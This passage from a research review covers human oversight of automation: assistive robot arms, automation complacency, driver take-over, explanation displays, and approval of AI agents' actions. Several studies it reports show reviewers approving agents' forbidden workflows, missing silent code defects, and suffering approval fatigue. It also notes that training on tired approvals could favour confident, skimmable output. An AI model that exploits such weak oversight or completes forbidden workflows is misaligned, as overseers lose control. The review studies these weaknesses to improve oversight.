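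De Winter and Dodou, in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations*, questioned whether better path tracking in a simulator is what matters for road safety. The speeding and the after-effects support their doubt, because both offset a benefit measured in routine driving. The experiments have not settled whether drivers should share control or trade it. De Winter and colleagues debated this in their classes for ten years and still treated it as an open question in 2022.

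### User studies in 2026

Zhou and colleagues tested whether people could use a game controller to correct a pretrained robot model when it went wrong. Thirteen people used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, and 14 did similar tasks in simulation. The researchers compared unassisted steering with takeover, equal blending and the agreement rule, which reduces the model's share of control when the person pushes against it.

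| Who controlled the arm | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% |
| Both, equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% |
| Both, agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| Both, takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% |

The person and model together did much better than either alone, which is a clear case of synergy. With the real arm, people steered for less than half the time. Takeover cut their average workload score from 54 to 36 out of 100, and nobody ranked unaided steering first.

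However, the test conditions made unaided steering difficult. People had 50 seconds for each attempt with the real arm, watched it through a webcam, and failed at once if they knocked anything over. When expert users worked in the same room as the arm on three other tasks, they succeeded every time without help. In another simulated benchmark, tripling the time limit raised unaided success from 47% to 87%. The model may therefore help most when people are new to the controls, short of time or unable to see properly.

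Equal blending gave no benefit in simulation, probably because one task required people to push against the model for a long time. The agreement rule lets the person prevail in such cases, which supports the principle that help should weaken when a person resists it. With the real arm, though, the agreement rule barely outperformed equal blending, and takeover had the highest success rate.

Genua and colleagues tested a method that gives the software more authority as its confidence in its estimate of the person's goal increases. People using this method took 4.4 seconds on average to pick an item, compared with 11.2 seconds for a method that let them steer until the hand was close and then took over. The faster method also cut joystick movement by 60%.

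The software's share of authority averaged 0.68 with the faster method and 0.23 with the slower one, yet people felt almost equally in control, with average ratings of 5.65 and 5.80 on a seven-point scale. A trial of 20 people could have missed a modest difference, but it showed no sign of the steep fall that Javdani and colleagues had found. A third method often pulled the hand towards the wrong item. It was the slowest, at 24.7 seconds, and scored only 3.1 for control. The trial didn't test unaided steering, so it doesn't show how much control people would have felt without help.

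In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to time assistance according to people's emotions. Thirty participants used two handles to control a pair of remote robotic arms. They put blocks into a cup, placed test tubes in a rack, and held a tube with one arm while inserting a block with the other. Ten people worked without help, ten received help triggered by fixed rules about the task, and ten received it when software judged that they were frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. The software estimated this from their faces, heart signals and arm movements. After a full second of evidence, it took over one arm and moved it to the next object, while the person kept control of the other.

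Participants then reviewed recordings of their own work and labelled how they had felt. In the group with emotion-based help, 79% of the labels were focused or happy, compared with 71% in the group with fixed help and 57% in the group with none. Negative feelings made up 11%, 9% and 13% of the labels, respectively. On the first task, mental workload was higher with either kind of help, averaging about 6 out of 10 compared with 4.3 without it, perhaps because people had to learn what the arms would do. Some people with fixed help concentrated so hard on the camera picture that they missed the on-screen message announcing the help, and then struggled with the arm.

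Participants' overall sense of control rose with assistance, from 5.8 out of 10 without help to 6.5 with fixed help and 7.4 with emotion-based help. This is the opposite of the result in the feeding trial, but the evidence is weak. Each condition was rated by a different group of ten people, and Liang and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences. The software also identified people's emotional state correctly only 26% of the time, so it is doubtful that timing the help well to their emotions raised the ratings. The group with emotion-based help gave the highest ratings for mastery but completed less of the test-tube task than the unaided group, 40% against 53%.

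### The sense of agency

The sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action and its outcome. The robot trials measured it only with questions such as whether people felt in control. Berberian and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, also used an indirect measure, based on people's tendency to judge the time between their own action and its result as shorter than it is. This effect weakens when they feel less responsible for the result. Volunteers supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. As the autopilot did more, the effect weakened and the volunteers' direct ratings of agency fell.

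Computer assistance can increase people's sense of agency. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had people steer a moving dot into a square with two keys. In one condition, the computer secretly ignored their mistaken key presses. The dot responded to fewer of their commands but reached the square sooner, and people felt more agency. People seem to judge their control partly by whether they get the result they intended.

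This could explain why the robot trials disagree. In the grasping trial, the arm sometimes moved unexpectedly, so people felt less control even though they finished sooner. Genua and colleagues' method usually helped people do what they already intended, and they rated it highly for predictability. The dot experiment also suggests that felt control is a poor guide to actual control. A wheelchair user might feel fully in charge of an arm that was discarding some of her commands, and notice only when she wanted something it had not predicted.

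Several design choices seem to ease the trade-off between performance and the person's sense of control. The most basic is to let the person choose the goal and automate the tedious movements, such as turning a fork to face the plate. The machine should also help while the work is difficult. When the person disagrees, the machine should yield, either by reducing its force or by handing over control completely. Steering studies suggest that the machine should also move roughly as the person would, although drivers who fought the wheel less did not necessarily like the guidance more. Displaying the robot's inferred goal might also help by making its movements less surprising.

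### Few participants with disabilities

Assistive arms are meant for people with disabilities, but most of these trials used able-bodied volunteers. Zhou and colleagues also tested their system at the home of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who worked large joysticks with his remaining shoulder movement. With the real arm, shared control cut his task times by 15.5% without changing his success rate. He still ranked unaided steering first and rated its workload at 27.5, compared with 37 to 44 for the three shared methods.

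His results don't show what other people with quadriplegia would prefer. He had extensive experience with robotic arms but no training with the shared methods, so he may have been comparing a familiar skill with an unfamiliar one. But Zhou and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants also preferred to keep control even when it made their performance worse. Someone who depends on others for many daily tasks may have particular reasons to value doing one herself, and designers can't learn how much she values it from the average task times of able-bodied students.

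The sessions were also short. Each drive in Melman and colleagues' simulator lasted about eight minutes, and Liang and colleagues' whole session took about 90 minutes. Some people in the grasping trial said they might like hindsight optimisation better with practice. A single session can't show whether months of use would have that effect, or would lead people to rely on the help and lose skill.

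A trial can cover only a few arrangements of objects. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) used simulation to search for situations in which hindsight optimisation fails. Their program varied the positions of bottles on a table and the errors in a simulated user's steering, and kept the cases that took longest. When two bottles stood one behind the other in front of the robot, the arm might never reach the one the user wanted, even with almost perfect steering. They reproduced some of the failures on a real robot. Engineers can use a search like this to choose table layouts for the next trial, but they still need human participants to learn whether people would notice the problem and find a way round it.

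## Laboratory studies of monitoring and taking back control

In the shared-control trials, people mostly kept a hand on the joystick or steering wheel. Many autonomous systems instead do the whole job while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this arrangement undermines itself. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

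1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Something is usually wrong when a person has to take over, so the job then demands more skill than normal operation does.
3. Skills and knowledge fade without use, and an operator who is not controlling a process does not build up a detailed picture of its current state.
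4. People cannot keep watching for long when almost nothing happens.
5. Automation therefore leaves the operator with a job that only somebody already in control could do well.

On the third premise, Bainbridge noted that an experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then cannot easily tell whether a fault or the correction is causing the swings. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone answering an alarm has no time to do this. For the fourth premise, she relied on vigilance research from around 1950, which found that even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

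She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Experiments can test changes in attention and awareness within an hour or so, but skill takes much longer to fade.

### Missing the machine's failures

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in two tanks, while software watched four gauges and corrected any that drifted. When the software missed a malfunction, the participant had 10 seconds from the start of the malfunction to notice it and press a key. A green "OK" light stayed on throughout.

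For half the participants, the software was equally reliable in every ten-minute block, catching either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions. For the others, it alternated between those two rates. After the first 40 minutes, people with the alternating software missed less than 20% of the malfunctions the software didn't catch, while people with the constant software missed a far larger share. When the software stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

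Surprisingly, people with the constant software did no better when it was poor than when it was good. The poor software missed 7 of 16 malfunctions, so a good record cannot explain why people neglected the gauges. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people settle early on a fixed attitude to a machine that behaves consistently. The instruction to focus on the other two tasks may also have contributed.

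This effect seems to require competing work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. That does not refute Bainbridge's fourth premise, because the sessions were short and malfunctions were frequent. In the 1992 experiment, a gauge drifted about every 40 seconds. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concluded that experts also become complacent and that simple practice does not cure it.

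### What more automation costs when it fails

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They calculated how consistently results got better or worse as automation increased, on a scale from −1 to 1. Routine performance improved with more automation (0.51), but performance after a breakdown got worse (−0.34), as did people's awareness of the situation (−0.29). Workload tended to fall, but the effect varied between experiments.

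The loss was sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. For the wheelchair user's robotic arm, that is the difference between software that outlines the cups within reach and software that picks one. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six had measured such performance, so the figure is more useful for deciding where to look for a loss than for estimating its size. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on. Designers who worry about breakdowns should therefore leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

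The analysis used rankings based on statistical significance, so it shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size in seconds or errors. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticize the use of levels as predictors, accept that the selection of experiments was reasonable. But they hold that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from simple tasks, so they would rather base design principles on evidence gathered in complex settings.

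### Taking back the wheel

Driving researchers have measured one part of Bainbridge's problem in detail, which is how long people take to regain control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. On average, drivers took 2.72 seconds to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a critical event. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 76 metres in that time.

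The table shows how the average changed between two conditions within the same experiment. The results for closed eyes, traffic and the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available rather than less | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
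| Other traffic rather than none | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 s |
| Some warning rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second take-over rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual warning alone | −1.41 s |

The first row shows why a short takeover time is a poor design target. Drivers given more time use some of it to check the mirrors and adjust their seating position. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took almost 20 seconds on average, which does not indicate danger. In some experiments, drivers under time pressure responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard.

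Several experiments also counted a take-over as complete once the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver could do that before noticing the lorry in the next lane. She would still lack what psychologists call situation awareness, which *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drones, describes as perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* argues that reaction time alone is too limited a measure of take-over quality, so it examines how long drivers need to stabilise the car after taking over.

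Averages also obscure the drivers who matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues note that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver asleep at the wheel, and that published averages left out people who never responded. They decline to say how much warning would be safe. Earlier reviews they cite considered less than 7 seconds too little for a fully distracted driver and about 10 seconds adequate, which is several times longer than drivers take on average to grab the wheel.

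### Several robots or agents at once

A remote supervisor may have to regain awareness of one robot while others keep moving. Engineers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. It compares how long each machine stays usefully active with how long each interaction takes. If a delivery robot works for 50 seconds after every 10 seconds of attention, one person could in theory run six of them.

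That calculation omits the time needed to work out what the next robot is doing, and it assumes that robots need help one at a time. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that a method for directing a supervisor to the robots most in need also assumes that people can switch between robots immediately. The survey also cites research in which supervising more robots raised workload and could reduce awareness.

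Recent experiments suggest that the interface affects how people divide their attention. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality display of a whole robot team with remote steering alone. People who could only steer often concentrated on one robot at a time, while those with the display sent robots to search different areas. Overall workload was almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale. The display users reported less frustration but more mental demand, although individual ratings varied widely. They may have put their effort into coordinating the team instead of steering.

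Two people can also share the work of handling a robot's failures. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 participants worked in pairs to resolve a nursing robot's failures, with one person beside the robot and the other at a remote screen. Pairs resolved more failures in time when software chose who should handle each one than when the robot alternated between the two people. Alternation is a weak baseline, since it can send an urgent problem to someone who is busy or in the wrong place.

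With software agents, the difficulty may be checking the work rather than reaching it quickly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially.

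Suppose an agent writes a program to merge two customer lists, and the program silently drops one of any two customers who share a name. A supervisor could test it on ten pairs of lists with no shared names and see ten correct results. An alarm that alerts inattentive supervisors would not help her find the error, because she was already paying attention. Bainbridge anticipated part of this problem by pointing out that a monitor needs to know what correct behaviour looks like, and that people often install a computer because their own judgement is not good enough for the task.

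### How well the remedies work

**Earlier and clearer warnings** have the strongest evidence in studies of driving. Drivers respond sooner to sound or vibration than to a light, and Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors rather than more elaborate alerts. Vibration may help remote supervisors too. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitoring ground and aerial vehicles rated their awareness higher when alerts included touch than when they were only visual, without any increase in workload. These are self-ratings, though, and the coding study suggests that people who feel well informed may still miss the fault.

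As with the lane-keeping aid, the machine must first detect its own problems, which the software with the green light did not do. Bainbridge added that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. She wanted alarms that monitor the other alarms, and machines whose failures are obvious. For instance, a delivery robot with a slipping wheel could report how much it is correcting its steering well before the corrections stop working.

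**Monitoring the supervisor's attention** is harder to get right. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites a system that used eye movements and behaviour to judge whether an operator's awareness was high or low, and was right 74% of the time in a simulated task with two robots. Suppose awareness is low 10% of the time and the system is equally accurate in both states. In 100 checks, it would flag about 7 of the 10 lapses and 23 of the 90 cases where awareness was high, so about three-quarters of its alerts would be false. A supervisor might soon ignore them. Eye tracking also cannot show whether someone looking at the right screen understands it.

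*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, suggests sometimes reversing the roles so that the machine checks the person's work, as a spelling checker does. This keeps the person active, but leaves them doing much of the work that automation was meant to save.

**Automation that adapts to workload** takes over tasks when a person is busy and returns them later. Parasuraman and colleagues tested a simple version in a separate experiment with 24 young adults, who spent ten minutes doing all three flight tasks by hand, ten with one task automated, and ten by hand again. Automating one task helped people with some of the others, though the benefit faded as they practised. Their performance showed no lasting loss when they took back the automated task. But the changes followed a fixed timetable, so the experiment did not show whether software can time them well.

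Bainbridge reviewed earlier studies in which an autopilot improved control in a complex cockpit simulator but worsened it when people had only one thing to control. These results support giving people automated help mainly when their workload is heavy. She also warned that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, and must know which tasks the computer is currently handling.

Bainbridge suggested **periodic manual work**, with operators controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that is impractical, practising on a simulator. The one-second gain at a second take-over shows that even one rehearsal can speed up the response, but not how long the gain lasts. Practice does not cure complacency, so it seems to help more with taking over than with noticing the need to, and a designer who schedules manual sessions would still need a good alarm.

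**Inserting test failures** might keep people watching, but Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. The complacency experiment gives both views some support. People caught more failures when reliability varied, but when it was constant, more frequent failures did not help them. If test failures work, their unpredictability probably matters more than their number. Making a real machine worse to keep its supervisor alert also creates the harm she is there to prevent. Pilots instead practise diagnosing faults safely in simulators. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis had trained people by exposing them to a first failure, so the analysis cannot show how much such training would reduce the drop in performance.

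### What a simulator session leaves out

Automation fails far too often in laboratory studies to represent everyday use. In the complacency experiment, the better of the two constant programs left people with a failure to catch every five minutes. A commuter who drives for an hour on 250 days a year and meets one failure a year would drive 3,000 times as long between failures. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a driving-simulator experiment in Delft, each participant received nine requests to take over, each between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation had started. Participants couldn't predict the exact moment because the timing was random, but they couldn't have forgotten that a request was coming.

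Only 5 of the 129 take-over studies used a real car. Drivers in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, which may make them slower to respond, while repeated trials make them faster. The comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than the times. For example, a handheld device probably slows drivers on a motorway too, but not necessarily by 1.33 seconds.

An hour-long laboratory study also cannot reproduce the months over which people stop noticing a machine that rarely needs their attention. Studies of driver attention on real roads partly address this limitation. People may also respond to a dull job in ways that experimenters have not anticipated. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

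## Laboratory studies of what a system should show and when it should ask

To correct a system, a person has to know what it is about to do. The system can display its next action or stop to ask for approval, and both take some of the person's attention. In experiments, displays helped most when people could quickly compare them with something they already knew. Requests for approval were less reliable because people often approved actions they should have refused.

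### Showing the robot's goal

In shared control, users usually have to guess from the robot arm's movements which object the software predicts they want. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a screen or a voice could convey this instead. Twenty-five volunteers from a university campus steered an arm with a game controller. In one task, they put sports drinks and mustard bottles on two shelves. In the other, they picked a pasta box, a plastic bottle and a metal can from a cluttered table and put each in the correct recycling bin.

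The software that estimated the goal and blended the commands stayed the same throughout. Only the display changed:

- **One box:** a tablet showed the camera picture with a box around the most likely object.
- **All boxes:** every possible object had a box, a name and a confidence score, with colours from red to green.
- **Short speech:** a voice named the new object whenever the software's best guess changed.
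- **Full speech:** the voice read out every object with a confidence above 40%, along with its score.

Everyone also did both tasks with help but no display, and with no help at all.

Belsare and colleagues measured how much of the time the software's best guess matched the object the task called for. All four displays improved the match compared with help alone and reduced the number of times the guess changed, which the researchers used as a measure of how much people had to correct it. No display did significantly better than another on either measure. Showing the best guess was therefore enough to improve coordination, and showing all the probabilities added no consistent gain, though a trial of this size could have missed a small one.

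The box probably helped because users could push towards the right bottle before the arm had gone far if the box was around the wrong one, and could ignore small oddities in the arm's path if it was around the right one. The number of changed guesses is an indirect measure, since a user who gave up correcting the arm would also produce few changes, though the match would then probably have got worse. Neither measure shows whether people finished sooner.

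People's favourite arrangement depended on the task:

| Favourite | Shelving | Recycling |
|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 52% | 16% |
| One box | 24% | 48% |
| Short speech | 12% | 16% |
| Full speech | 0% | 8% |
| Help without a display | 8% | 4% |
| No help | 4% | 8% |

One participant liked the confidence scores while shelving but said of the cluttered table, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers." Trust rose significantly only when people had the single box in the recycling task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. Belsare and colleagues advise designers to show less in cluttered scenes, which is plausible, but the two tasks differed in more than clutter.

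Belsare and colleagues also recommend pictures over speech, which participants rated lower for understanding and trust. A few participants preferred short speech because they could keep their eyes on the arm. For the wheelchair user, the results support an arm that lights up the cup it is heading for, although the researchers have not yet tested their displays with people who have motor impairments.

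### Explanations and forced reflection

The arm's user knows which cup she wants, so she can tell at a glance whether the box is around the right one. People who take advice from software often don't know the right answer. Designers add explanations to help them notice bad advice, but people may instead treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared explanations with cognitive forcing functions, which are small obstacles that make people think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In an online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI gave advice, but failed to recognise the crucial ingredient in a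 quarter of the meals. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, commit to their own answer first or wait 30 seconds.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with a plain explanation and 48% of the time with an obstacle. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with the explanation and 27% with the obstacle. People with no AI found it in 49%, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

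Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with the obstacles, 56% with plain explanations and 42% without AI. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people did slightly worse with obstacles (roughly 67%) than with plain explanations (72%), perhaps because they also rejected some good advice. Obstacles are therefore most useful where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

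When the advice was wrong, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit varied between people. Among those who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who got both the ingredient and the substitute right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

Later experiments also gave mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Prompting them to examine a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forced reflection did not reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

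*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Suppose an agent recommends rejecting an invoice. If it links to the contract clause that forbids the payment, a manager can check the clause in seconds. If it instead gives a total and lists 40 earlier payments, she has to add them up herself and may just accept the total.

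### Act, ask or do nothing

A system can also ask the person what she wants, but asking interrupts her. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email the user opened, estimated the probability that she would want to schedule something, and could fill in a calendar entry for her.

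The rule compares the expected value of each option. Suppose a secretary agent could accept a meeting on behalf of a research-group leader. Accepting is worth +10 if she wants the meeting and −20 if she does not. Asking her costs 2, doing nothing is worth 0, and p is the probability that she wants the meeting. The expected values are:

- **Act:** 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- **Ask:** 10p − 2, because the agent then accepts only if she says yes
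- **Do nothing:** 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when 10p > 2, which means p > 0.2. Acting is better than asking when 30p − 20 > 10p − 2, which means p > 0.9. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.9.

| Probability that she wants the meeting | Act | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17 | −1 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | −5 | 3 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.80 | 4 | 6 | 0 | Ask |
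| 0.95 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Act |

More generally, if a wanted action brings a benefit B, an unwanted one does harm H, and asking costs c, the agent should ask when

c/B < p < 1 − c/H

If the harm were 200 instead of 20, the agent should ask until it was 99% sure. If the harm stayed at 20 but the group leader were in the middle of a lecture and an interruption cost 5, asking would be best only when the agent's confidence was between 0.5 and 0.75. Once the cost exceeds about 6.7, asking is never the best option. The off-switch model, in which a robot may wait for a person's permission, leaves out this cost, which is partly why waiting looks attractive there.

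Horvitz let LookOut's users set the values or the two thresholds. He also gave the system an option between acting fully and asking, so when it could not identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. To time LookOut's offers of help, he collected data on how long people read a message before they wanted help. His paper shows how to calculate the thresholds, but it does not show how much people gain from them, because he did not compare the rule with simpler ones, such as always asking.

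### Checking a task with many steps

Horvitz's rule covers one decision at a time. A software agent may take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) therefore extended the question to whole tasks in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people use agents to plan trips, shop and edit pictures. Most checked the result and, if it looked wrong, went through the steps from the beginning, corrected the first error and had the agent redo the rest.

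The researchers turned this pattern into a calculation that combines the chance of an error at each step with the time people need to check, diagnose and redo the work, then places the checks to minimise the expected total time. They tested it with 48 people and simulated agents that took 8 to 16 steps to fill a shopping basket, edit a picture or play a cooking game. The average time fell by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds with scheduled checks. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

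Checks during the task saved about 29% of the time if the agent went wrong early and 2% if it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% if it went wrong late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, and the schedule assumed that the agent got 87.5% to 93% of its steps right. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks. The calculation is also based only on time, so a designer would still have to add a compulsory check before a step such as permanently deleting a file.

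### Approving an agent's actions

Both calculations assume that people give the right answer when the system asks. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who each decided whether to approve 12 actions by software agents. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. In one, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent had copied the raw invoices into that file several steps earlier.

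Each participant used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Approved forbidden actions | Approved legitimate actions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

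The last display told reviewers that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and left them to judge whether the instructions allowed it. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it better could be due to chance, with a 95% interval running from 20 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals to 4 points more. The statement gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions with each of the two fullest displays.

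These error rates greatly weaken the case for asking. If the group leader approved wanted and unwanted meetings as often as reviewers with the short description approved legitimate and forbidden actions, asking would be the best option only when p was between 0.64 and 0.71, instead of between 0.2 and 0.9. With the error rates of the best display, the range would be 0.51 to 0.79. But reviewers took twice as long with that display, and if that doubled the penalty for asking from 2 to 4, the range would almost disappear. Real error rates will differ, especially where forbidden requests are rare, but a designer who adds approval requests without measuring error rates may be adding work for very little protection.

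Hossain and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, too short to show what happens after hundreds of requests. The expected result is that people get used to the prompts and stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard it as a core weakness of confirmation prompts. In a simulation of a reviewer who tires, *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found that sending every action for approval was less safe than sending only some, but this result follows from the simulation's assumptions about how people tire.

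*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent take every action without asking, since they could otherwise face hundreds of permission prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a request to run a program called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. The reports do not show how common such problems are.

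A recent failure seems to make people more careful, but not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* studied people overseeing a coding agent and found that they fixed only 28 of 71 defects that the supplied tests had missed. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They fixed 12 of 24 such defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a warning helps most when it comes with the task that needs attention.

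Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skill and attention to people who approve AI agents' work, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will produce more of it. Their August 2026 paper proposes measures of six kinds:

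- **Friction:** reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- **Choice of decisions:** the agent asks only where human judgement matters and groups related actions, while software checks the rest.
- **Monitoring:** the employer plants known errors and tracks whether reviewers are spending less time on each request.
- **Training:** reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.
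- **Scheduling:** reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long jobs.
- **Roles:** nobody approves work that they would profit from approving, and output targets do not penalise careful checking.

This is a position paper, and nobody has tested all its proposals together. The experiments give some support to choosing carefully which decisions to ask people about, and mixed support to adding friction. Planted errors would show whether reviewers were still paying attention. Unlike the artificial failures that Bainbridge opposed, they need not disrupt the real work if somebody removes them afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. Breaks and rotation have the advantage of not relying on people to notice when they are tired.

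Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. This explains why supervising agents is harder, but not why people could never learn to do it. Their evidence that this work is already doing lasting damage includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which measures how well people review agents over time. Hossain and colleagues' results count against another objection, that better displays will solve the problem, since reviewers with the best display still approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions.

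### Whether the pair beats its better member

Better displays and well-timed questions should help a person and a machine achieve synergy, which means doing better together than either does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the pair did better than the person alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23.

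The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
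| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. For example, someone who can recognise most birds can see when the AI has confused two of them, while someone who can hardly spot a fake review has little basis for overruling the AI.

Pairs lost 0.27 on tasks in which people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks in which they created something, such as a text or picture. That gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference overall. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. They averaged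 a gain of 0.22, but this result is too uncertain to show that dividing the work is better.

These experiments predate today's much stronger AI systems. If the pattern still holds, stronger AI would make losses more common, since people would more often be the weaker party. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out tasks that the person or the AI could not do alone, which excludes some of the strongest reasons for a partnership. For example, a wheelchair user who can't lift a cup without a robotic arm benefits from the arm even if researchers can't calculate the synergy.

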